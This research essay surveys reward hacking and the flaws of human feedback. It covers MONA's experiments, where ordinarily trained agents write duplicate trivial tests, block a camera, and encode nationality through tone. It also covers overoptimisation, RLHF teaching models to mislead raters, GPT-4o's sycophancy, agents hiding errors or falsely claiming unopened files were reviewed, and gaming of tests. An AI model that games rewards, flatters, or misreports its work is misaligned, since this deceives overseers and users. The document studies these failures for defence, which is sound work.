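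Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinarily trained agent can gain by controlling the situation its action produces and all later situations and rewards. They also prove that an agent trained with MONA can gain only by controlling the situation its action immediately produces and the reward and approval for that step.

The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a reason to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training counts towards that action. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation. In MONA, later rewards don't count towards the current action, so no such path runs through a later situation.

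The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates. An agent might take a first step because it looks good to the overseer, and then find that this step has made a hack possible. A model could also plan a hack because of goals it picked up elsewhere in its training. And the agent still has a reason to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading a rater to expect good results.

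### Ten copies of one test

The team tried MONA on short programming problems with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve much. In the first step, the model read a description of a problem and wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of Gemini scored these for validity and correctness. The scoring criteria did not include whether the tests covered the whole problem. In the second step, the model wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

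The researchers ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each, using the same rewards for both. They then checked the programs with tests that weren't used in training.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. On a problem that required a program to sort a list, the test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. The program returned its input unchanged, so it passed all ten tests without being able to sort. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinarily trained model wrote programs that always returned the same answer.

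The ordinarily trained model earned the higher measured reward, but its programs did worse on the separate tests. A developer who chose by measured reward would have picked the model that wrote worse programs. The separate tests could show this because neither model had written them or trained on them.

The researchers gave the test score only a tenth of the weight of the program score, so ordinary training strongly favored slightly worse tests if they made the program easier to write. Under MONA, this weighting doesn't affect which tests earn the most reward, because the agent can't trade one step's reward for another's.

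Filan asked why MONA should favour thorough tests, given that ten copies of a correct test are all correct. Lindner replied that the copy of Gemini scoring the tests probably gave some credit for thoroughness, even though its instructions didn't mention it. He thinks this makes it a fair stand-in for a human rater, who can't judge tests perfectly but would find it odd to see the same one ten times. If the scorer judged only correctness, he would expect the model's initial habits to decide which tests it wrote, since training would favour neither thorough nor repetitive ones, but the team did not run that version. The experiment therefore shows that a slight and imperfect preference for good first steps can be enough, provided that later rewards don't outweigh it.

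### Blocking the camera

To study longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used a simple game on a grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, with a limit of 50 moves. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with a box, which lets it score with both boxes. An intended solution that takes 6 moves would score 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 points, while a cheat that takes 20 moves would score 2 − 0.20 = 1.80.

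The researchers built the approval from a reference player that only ever pushes in one box. A move's approval was the reward that this player could expect to earn afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help a player who will stop at one box anyway, so the move gets no extra approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from data that the DeepMind team had released:

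| Training | Pushed in one box | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

This approval came from a player that was already perfect at the intended task. No developer would have such a player in practice, so the team added random errors to the approval. When the approval was poor, an agent that looked only one move ahead often failed, but the researchers could compensate by counting the rewards of several moves during training. Lindner told Filan that with noisy approval, counting roughly 5 to 15 moves still produced the intended behaviour. Counting many more led the agent to discover the cheat. This safe range narrowed as the approval got worse.

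In another version, the team started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating. This shows that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the cheat.

Random errors are a mild test of imperfect approval, and Lindner accepts that systematic errors could be more dangerous if they rewarded the first step of a hack. Human raters' known errors are often systematic, such as their preference for long and confident answers, so the game probably makes imperfect approval look safer than it would be with human raters.

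### Approval that already contains the result

One experiment directly relevant to hindsight ratings used a two-step task in which a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers designed the task so that decisions based on the applicant's nationality earned more reward, although they did not want the model to use nationality. They still trained the model one step at a time, but they changed how a summary earned approval. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision matched the answer in the data.

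The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy's decisions followed the tone. Changing only the nationality on an application affected the outcome. The hacking returned even though no later reward counted towards the first step, because the approval for that step already depended on the result. The same would happen with the billing tests if the company approved a set of tests only after seeing how well a patch did on them.

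Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, the overseer judges whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. This rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. The team expects it will often be better to ask whether the step would help the agent finish, without letting the overseer see what the agent does next. Less safe options include having a more powerful predictor make the forecast, and simulating the rest of the task with either the overseer or the agent in control. In the least safe option, the overseer waits for the real result and rewards the step based on it, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The team tested only a few of these options, so most of the ranking is based on argument.

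### What the method costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't see the point of. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's 37th move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example shows a smaller drawback than they suggest. Lee Sedol took the move seriously as soon as he returned to the board, and commentators soon began to see sense in it, so a top player might have approved it even though a good amateur would not. Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of an amateur-level player and measuring how far it could surpass its overseer. This would quantify the drawback, and the true quality of play is easy to measure in Go.

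The agent can outperform its overseer to some extent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward a given expert would expect to earn afterwards, the trained policy will earn at least as much as the expert. Lindner says he finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to come up with one. However, the experts in the study by Wen and colleagues had trouble judging which proposals would work.

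MONA also doesn't stop an agent from misleading the rater within a single step. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear gets approval immediately. In the programming task, the model could write a program that listed every test's input next to its expected answer, and the penalty for long code, rather than MONA, discouraged this. The team argues that hacks confined to one step are easier to detect and prevent, and advises developers to make each step as large as the overseer can accurately judge. Each step must also be too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage, and nobody knows how small that is for very capable systems.

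For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised better monitoring first, because people could still usually detect reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. But they expect monitoring to become less reliable if developers also use its results in training. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts sending emails containing malicious code, and a simple scanner catches it. If ordinary training then penalises the agent whenever the scanner finds something, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, training would not reward compressing the code, because doing so would not make the step look more useful to the overseer.

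### A first attempt at learned approval

In March 2026, Heath tried replacing the perfect reference player in the camera game with approval learned from data. He trained one small model to estimate the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to estimate the probability that it would lead to cheating. A move's approval was the first probability minus the second.

In the best run with this kind of approval, the agent never cheated, but it pushed in a single box only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original version of MONA. The rest of the time, it mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating tells us little about whether learned approval is safe. The runs were also very short, with 768 to 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in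 the original work, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Longer training might teach the agent to do the task or to cheat.

The design also requires somebody to label examples of cheating to train the second model, but MONA is intended for cases where the overseer can't recognise cheating. Heath did not test the end of the ranking where approval depends most on results, which is where Farquhar and colleagues expect the trouble.

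### Inflated expectations and arranged results

MONA and hindsight simulation address different faults. If a chatbot in the simulated shop gave a customer false hopes for a television, an overseer who shared those hopes would approve of the purchase, and MONA would reward the chatbot. A rater who first saw the simulated result would not approve. Hindsight simulation therefore removes the chatbot's incentive to inflate the rater's expectations, but MONA does not.

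The advantage is reversed for the coding agent that changes the error counter. A simulation of the next six months would include the altered counter and show the rater a record without errors, so a hindsight rating could reward the agent for changing the counter. Liang and colleagues hide the conversation from the simulator, but this does not help when the agent has changed what the simulator measures. MONA removes the incentive to make such a change for later rewards, but a reviewer who mistook the change for an improvement would still reward it.

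Farquhar and colleagues think future systems with superhuman abilities would be safer with foresight ratings, combined with other methods for catching single-step hacks. They present the frozen-copy experiment as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback. It is good evidence that using results in feedback can reintroduce multi-step hacking, but it did not test Liang and colleagues' method. Approval in the experiment was automatic and depended on whether a decision was correct. A human rater who saw both the summary and the simulated decision might have objected to how the model reached it.

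Whether it is better to collect ratings before or after the outcome depends on whether the system can influence how the outcome looks. The shop's chatbots couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution, so showing raters the result was safe and evidently useful. An agent that writes its own tests or maintains the company's records can change how the result looks, so it may be better to train on a competent reviewer's forecast.

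A company that uses MONA can still look at the results. If the company never uses the count of wrong invoices in training, training gives the agent no incentive to distort that count, which makes it a better check on the reviewers' forecasts. Training many agents and keeping the one with the lowest count would weaken this check, because this would select for agents that happen to distort the record.

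### Whether a prediction market can give approval

Farquhar and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how accurate the overseer's forecast is allowed to be. In their paper, they listed prediction markets, where people bet on future events, among the acceptable sources of approval, and said the main thing to avoid is using the actual outcome. In a post about three months later, they ruled out letting a person consult a highly accurate simulator of the future, such as a prediction market, and then rate the outcome it predicts.

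These statements can be partly reconciled. A market's forecast is not the actual outcome, so using one follows the paper's rule. But if the market accurately predicts the measured reward, A(i) becomes almost equal to the sum of later rewards that MONA was supposed to leave out. Adding r(i) then restores the ordinary objective, along with the incentive to arrange results. The paper also contains a proof that MONA with ideal approval finds a policy that earns the highest possible measured reward. This is desirable if the measure is right, but if the measure can be hacked, that policy may be a hack.

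The paper includes a version of this warning in its ranking of approval methods. Traders who notice that an agent has set up a hack might bet on a high reward without telling the overseer why. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. Lindner told Filan that a market might still work if no traders foresaw the hack, but could fail if some did.

The later rule is therefore the better guide, and the paper's permission needs a condition. An overseer can use a market for information about a plan, such as whether the government will change the tax rate in the fourth month, but should approve the plan only if the reasons for it make sense, not just because traders expect a good final score. In the billing example, traders betting on the recorded number of wrong invoices would raise their forecast of success once they learned that the agent had disabled the counter.

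The same problem can arise without a market. Filan describes a rater who can tell that a plan will produce a high reward but not that it will do so by bad means, for example because the agent has set up a company whose methods are hard to follow. The rater would have no reason to favour the plan if they couldn't foresee the reward, and would reject it if they understood the methods. Lindner thinks people will rarely be in this position, because anyone who can predict the result that well will usually also see how it will come about. Neither had an experiment with human raters to settle the question.

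## How models learn to exploit raters

Raters make mistakes whether they judge a step in advance or after seeing the outcome. Training on their ratings makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score well only because raters misjudge them.

Suppose the company's coding system writes three kinds of patch. Of its patches, 60% are obviously faulty and get a score of 1, 39% are sound and get 2, and 1% look unusually tidy but charge some customers twice, and these get 3. If the company draws two patches at random and only one is sound, the score favours the sound one 98% of the time. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n patches and the company keeps the one with the highest score:

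| Patches written (n) | Average score of the chosen patch | Chance that it is sound | Chance that it is tidy but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 39% | 1% |
| 8 | 2.06 | 91% | 8% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 37% | 63% |
| 300 | 2.95 | 5% | 95% |

Writing eight patches instead of one helps a lot, because the score is very good at filtering out the obviously faulty ones. Beyond eight, more attempts mainly increase the chance of getting a patch that is tidy but wrong. The score keeps rising, so a company that looked only at the score would choose to write 300 patches.

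Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates what the item is worth. Reinforcement learning can overoptimise more than best-of-n, because it changes the policy to write high-scoring patches more often. A flaw too rare to show up when developers tested the reward model can then become typical.

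### Which errors do harm

Some errors in a score are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking of the outputs unchanged.

Random errors waste effort but need not reverse the result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where the score is true quality plus independent noise and both follow a normal curve:

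expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and noise vary equally, an output that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. A higher score still indicates a better output, but it overstates the difference.

Quality falls when optimisation favours the outputs that the score overrates most. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learned to favour length because longer answers were better throughout its training data. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where extra words no longer help. A policy can exploit raters' liking for confident and agreeable answers in the same way.

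For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues prove that average quality can change direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem therefore allows steady improvement, although they describe the rise and fall as inevitable and a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeats the claim. A developer can't tell from the score which case applies. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best n needs true quality scores for some outputs, so the developer still needs a verifier.

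### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how quality rises and falls. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against a smaller reward model and tracked the large one's score, which they treated as real quality. For best-of-n, the results closely followed this formula:

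R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in real quality. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β sets how quickly it falls as d grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5, where the gain is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At d = 10 the gain is 10 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the outputs are no better than before optimisation, even though the smaller reward model may score them much higher.

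Those values show the shape of the curve but are far beyond what anyone could test. In best-of-n sampling, d² equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion attempts at each prompt. The largest run used 60,000 attempts, which corresponds to d of about 3.2. A less reliable reward model might have β = 0.25, which puts the peak at d = 2, or about 150 attempts. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing runs of up to 1,000 attempts, then tested it on the 60,000-attempt run, which makes the good fit more convincing.

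For reinforcement learning, the formula is R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results and less overoptimisation. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments it improved real quality no more than stopping training early did. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

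Developers can also collect fresh ratings of the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so retraining adds βd log k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round is worth less than the one before. This is a calculation from the fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment.

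Fresh ratings can correct a reward model that has misread the raters, but not the raters' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. The study treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition, so if that model had shared a human tendency to favor tidy patches, a tidy but wrong patch would have counted as a success.

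In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much additional data helps. Their standard of quality was again a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and they trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Growth in line with log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly. The pattern also held when they randomly changed a third of the labels. They advise letting d² grow only about as fast as log M, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

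The same curve appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training a model on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The model's score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while its rubric score kept rising to 72%.

### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two small language models to test whether training a model makes people worse at judging its outputs. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers checked the answers and had three minutes per question, during which they could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python checked the programs and had ten minutes for each, during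 which they could run it. Both groups judged whether single outputs were correct instead of giving preference ratings, and they earned more for being right.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. A false approval is a wrong output that a rater calls correct:

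| Task and source of reward | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, taken from the first and last rows. In relative terms, false approvals rose by about 60% on both tasks.

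Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but raters approved between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs. In the first reading experiment, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier. The trained reading model produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more persuasive fabricated evidence. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed the few tests that raters wrote.

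When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### The dispute over the reading experiments

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. In the reading experiments, the reward models received the question, the answers and the argument but never the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. The policy received only the beginning of each passage. When the critics used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, it judged that nearly nine in ten no longer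 contained enough information to answer the question, which would leave the policy little to learn except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, which was based on Chatbot Arena votes, and found no support for the original claim. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose to about 70% during training, along with the reward. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new instructions must explain part of the difference. They did not test these two changes separately or repeat the study with human raters.

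The original team replied that it had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real raters don't have time to check a long text. It also said that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that it had never told the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded them for doing so. The team stands by its claim but accepts that people may disagree about which deception counts as intended. The point about hurried raters is reasonable, but it doesn't justify training a policy on questions it could not answer.

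The measurements of human judgement are still valid, because real people did approve more wrong outputs after this training. The reading experiments show how persuasive a policy can become when it has little chance of being right. But they are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, because developers would normally let the policy read the text it has to answer questions about.

The criticism weakens the programming result less. The critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, but they did not rerun this experiment and would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. However, the reward here came from simple tests, so the result shows how training on weak tests can mislead raters but provides little evidence about training on preference ratings.

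### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The critics accept that optimising for human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

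OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the votes probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

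Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody specifically reported flattery. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for flattery. The company launched the model because of the good results, despite the testers' vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

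OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because it measured success partly by the same kind of votes. The expert testers also gave human judgements, but they compared the model with OpenAI's written principles, so their opinion could contradict the votes. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over such concerns even when user trials look good, and that it is adding tests for flattery.

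OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its account includes no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so we can't say how much of the flattery came from the votes. The votes are a plausible cause, since thumbs-up votes on Claude's answers show a similar pattern.

### Raters who see only part of the work

People who rate AI agents often see only a log or a final report, whereas ChatGPT's users could read every flattering answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what training rewards when raters have to guess what they can't see.

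One of their examples involves an agent that installs software while a person reviews the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 to the billing company and a failed one is worth −1. If the agent hides the error message, a failure is worth −1.2 because it is harder to repair. The installation succeeds 60% of the time. When the log is empty, the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the software, which would be worth 0. The reviewer therefore values an empty log at 0.1 × (−1.2) = −0.12.

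| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Installs and hides any error | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Does not install | 0 | −0.12 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks much better to the reviewer, so training on the reviewer's ratings teaches the agent to hide them. Training would teach the agent to show errors only if the reviewer believed that an empty log means a hidden failure more than 83% of the time. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on a version of this problem, the agents stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

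The researchers call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy makes raters overestimate its work. They also describe overjustification, in which the policy accepts a worse result to stop raters from underestimating its work. For example, an agent might fill the log with details that the reviewer doesn't want to read, to prove that the installation worked. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both with his childhood chores in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, while carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents would see him working is overjustification.

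Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to raters is not actually the best, it must do at least one of these things compared with the best policy. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula given their beliefs, and a fixed link between what happens and what raters see. Trial and error is enough to produce this behavior, so the proof does not assume that the policy understands the rater or intends to deceive.

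If developers knew what raters believed when they saw each log, they could correct the reward for those beliefs. In four small tests, training on raw ratings never found the best policy, while training on the corrected reward found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. The correction can't supply information that the ratings lack. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so no number of ratings of those logs will show how much raters would mind this.

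Misleading reports are common among current agents, although nobody has shown that training on partial views is the cause. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it did not tell the user, so roughly half of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in these runs as in runs where they opened every file.

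Serious cases seem to be much rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. This is compatible with the first study's figure, because that study set tasks with many files to read and counted any undisclosed gap, while Zhang counted only severe cases.

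### Automatic tests are open to gaming too

A company can instead reward outcomes that a program can check. Flattery and a confident tone don't affect automatic tests, but the tests cover only part of what the company wants, and a policy can learn to pass them without doing the task. An agent may also interfere with a later measurement, which is the multi-step hacking that MONA addresses.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the problem with 30 programming tasks, from a small data-reading tool to an operating system kernel. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately, but not the tests that check whether the features work together as a user would need. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, though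 some of it may come from ordinary mistakes, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. Either way, a company that saw only the visible test results would overestimate how well the program works.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models intend to get around the task. On hard coding problems, nearly every leading model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, even though the researchers had strengthened the test environment against this. Because the problems were hard, the result doesn't show how often models try this in ordinary programming work.

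Such behaviour is easier to detect with tests than with ratings. A developer can keep some tests hidden and, within hours, measure the gap between the model's scores on the visible and hidden tests. Measuring how often raters approve wrong answers requires an answer key. But a rater may notice a problem that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's expert testers did. A developer who trains on tests can therefore still learn from human reviewers, if they look at the work and not just at the agent's report of it.

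The rates are also changing quickly. A December 2026 report, covered by Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, found that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Figures from earlier in the year may be too high for these models.

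## How raters' incentives distort the ratings

A paid rater wants a decent hourly wage, and a visitor to a public voting site may want a favourite model to win. Either incentive can lead to ratings that don't reflect what the rater thinks of the AI outputs.

### What each kind of pay rewards

Suppose the billing company pays reviewers 50 cents for each pair of patches they compare. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each pair earns $10 an hour, and one who spends 20 seconds earns $90. The hurried reviewer may choose at random or pick whichever patch looks shorter.

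Reviewers who choose at random do less harm than reviewers who share a shortcut. If careful reviewers prefer one patch 73% of the time and a fifth of all reviewers choose at random, that patch still wins 68% of its comparisons. The gap between the scores shrinks, but the order stays the same. A shared shortcut can reverse the order. If 60% of careful reviewers prefer the sound patch, but 30% of all reviewers always take the shorter, faulty one, the sound patch wins only 42% of the time.

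The company could try to discourage hurried work by paying 10 cents whenever a reviewer's choice matches another reviewer's. Suppose a reviewer thinks patch B is better but expects 65% of the others to choose A. Choosing A earns 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 cents on average, and choosing B earns 3.5 cents. The penalty for honesty is largest for a reviewer who notices something the others miss. If a tidy patch hides a rounding error and nine in ten reviewers choose it, a reviewer who spots the error can expect to earn 1 cent for an honest choice and 9 cents for agreeing with the rest.

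*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a condition under which paying raters for matching each other's answers rewards honesty. Whatever answer a rater reaches, they must think another rater is most likely to give the same one. This assumption is reasonable when the better output is obvious, but it fails when only a few raters have the relevant knowledge.

Another approach is to mix in test comparisons with known answers and pay raters a bonus for getting them right. To earn it, raters have to take care over every comparison, unless they can recognise the tests and work only on those. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), researchers gave 90 raters nine comparisons each, including two tests, with a bonus for passing both. Raters who passed were more accurate on the other seven comparisons. Tests that looked like ordinary comparisons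 identified good raters better than obvious tests did.

Two tests are too few to reliably distinguish careful raters from those who guess. A rater who guesses at random passes both 25% of the time, while a careful rater who is right 90% of the time fails at least one 19% of the time. With ten tests and a pass mark of eight, the guesser passes about 5% of the time and the careful rater 93%.

Test items also need a right answer, which many preference questions lack. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes showing raters a random subset of their pairs again and rewarding consistency. This would expose people who choose at random, but not those who always pick the longer answer, because their choices would be consistent.

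### How much careless work there is

A few people can account for most of the bad ratings. *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020) examined comparisons of chatbot replies by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All 54 choices of a clearly worse reply came from the same seven workers. In *Spot The Bot* (2020), raters judged whether each participant in a conversation was a person or a program. Depending on the set of conversations, between 7.5% and 22.8% of raters were right less than half the time. The ranking of the chatbots stayed stable when the researchers removed everyone who scored below 75%, so careless raters don't always change the result.

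Careless votes can change a model's ranking when the models are close. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and replaced 10% of them with random choices. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places out of 64, one fell five places and one did not move. Nobody knows what share of the site's real votes are careless.

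These votes are hard to find afterwards because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed students unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, and even they agreed little more than chance would predict. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people tend to agree more about which models are better than about single answers.

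Asking raters to explain their ratings in writing can also help. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of ratings about how AI agents handle private information, required a reason for every rating. A language model flagged poor explanations, and the researchers reviewed raters who had many flags and removed all the work of those who had done badly. They also dropped clearly rushed ratings. But a rater can now get a specific, well-written reason from a chatbot in seconds.

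### Raters who ask a language model

Many crowdworkers began using language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) repeated an earlier summarisation task on Mechanical Turk and estimated from the workers' keystrokes and summaries that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed responses from language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another site for paid online work, said they used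 language models for open-ended questions.

All these figures are for written answers. A preference rating takes one click, so a rater saves less typing by using a model, but the click also leaves no text that could reveal the model's use. The researchers in the survey most often recognised AI use by its writing style or by unusually fast answers. Of these two signs, only speed would show up in a preference rating, and a rater can hide it by waiting before clicking.

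Developers can make it less convenient for raters to use AI. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers told raters not to use AI, blocked known AI browsing agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied text. In every set of 30 posts, they also included three items with instructions to choose a particular label. These items catch raters who aren't reading, but a language model can also follow the instructions.

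Raters who secretly use AI aren't necessarily less accurate than they would be on their own. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 165 crowdworkers did labelling tasks from published studies, with copying and pasting disabled and several checks for bots. The workers agreed with the studies' human annotators less often than language models did. A company that keeps only the raters who best match its experts may therefore favour those who secretly consult a model.

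Ratings are no longer an independent check when raters rely on a model similar to the one they are rating. If reviewers judge a language model's patches by asking a similar model, they may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the patches, and the developer will think that people have approved the work.

### Organised voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, doesn't pay for votes, but outsiders can profit from its rankings. A high rank is good advertising for a developer, and people also bet on the results. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on March 31* reports $936,000 in trades on one such bet in 2025. In the post *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, Castle, a company that sells protection against bots, describes another bet on which company will lead Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December 2026.

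A gambler's fake votes only have to count until the bet pays out. In June 2026, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of a song, and the song fell from first to fourth on a chart. A betting site had already paid people who had bet on the song to come first. There is no public proof that gamblers bought the streams.

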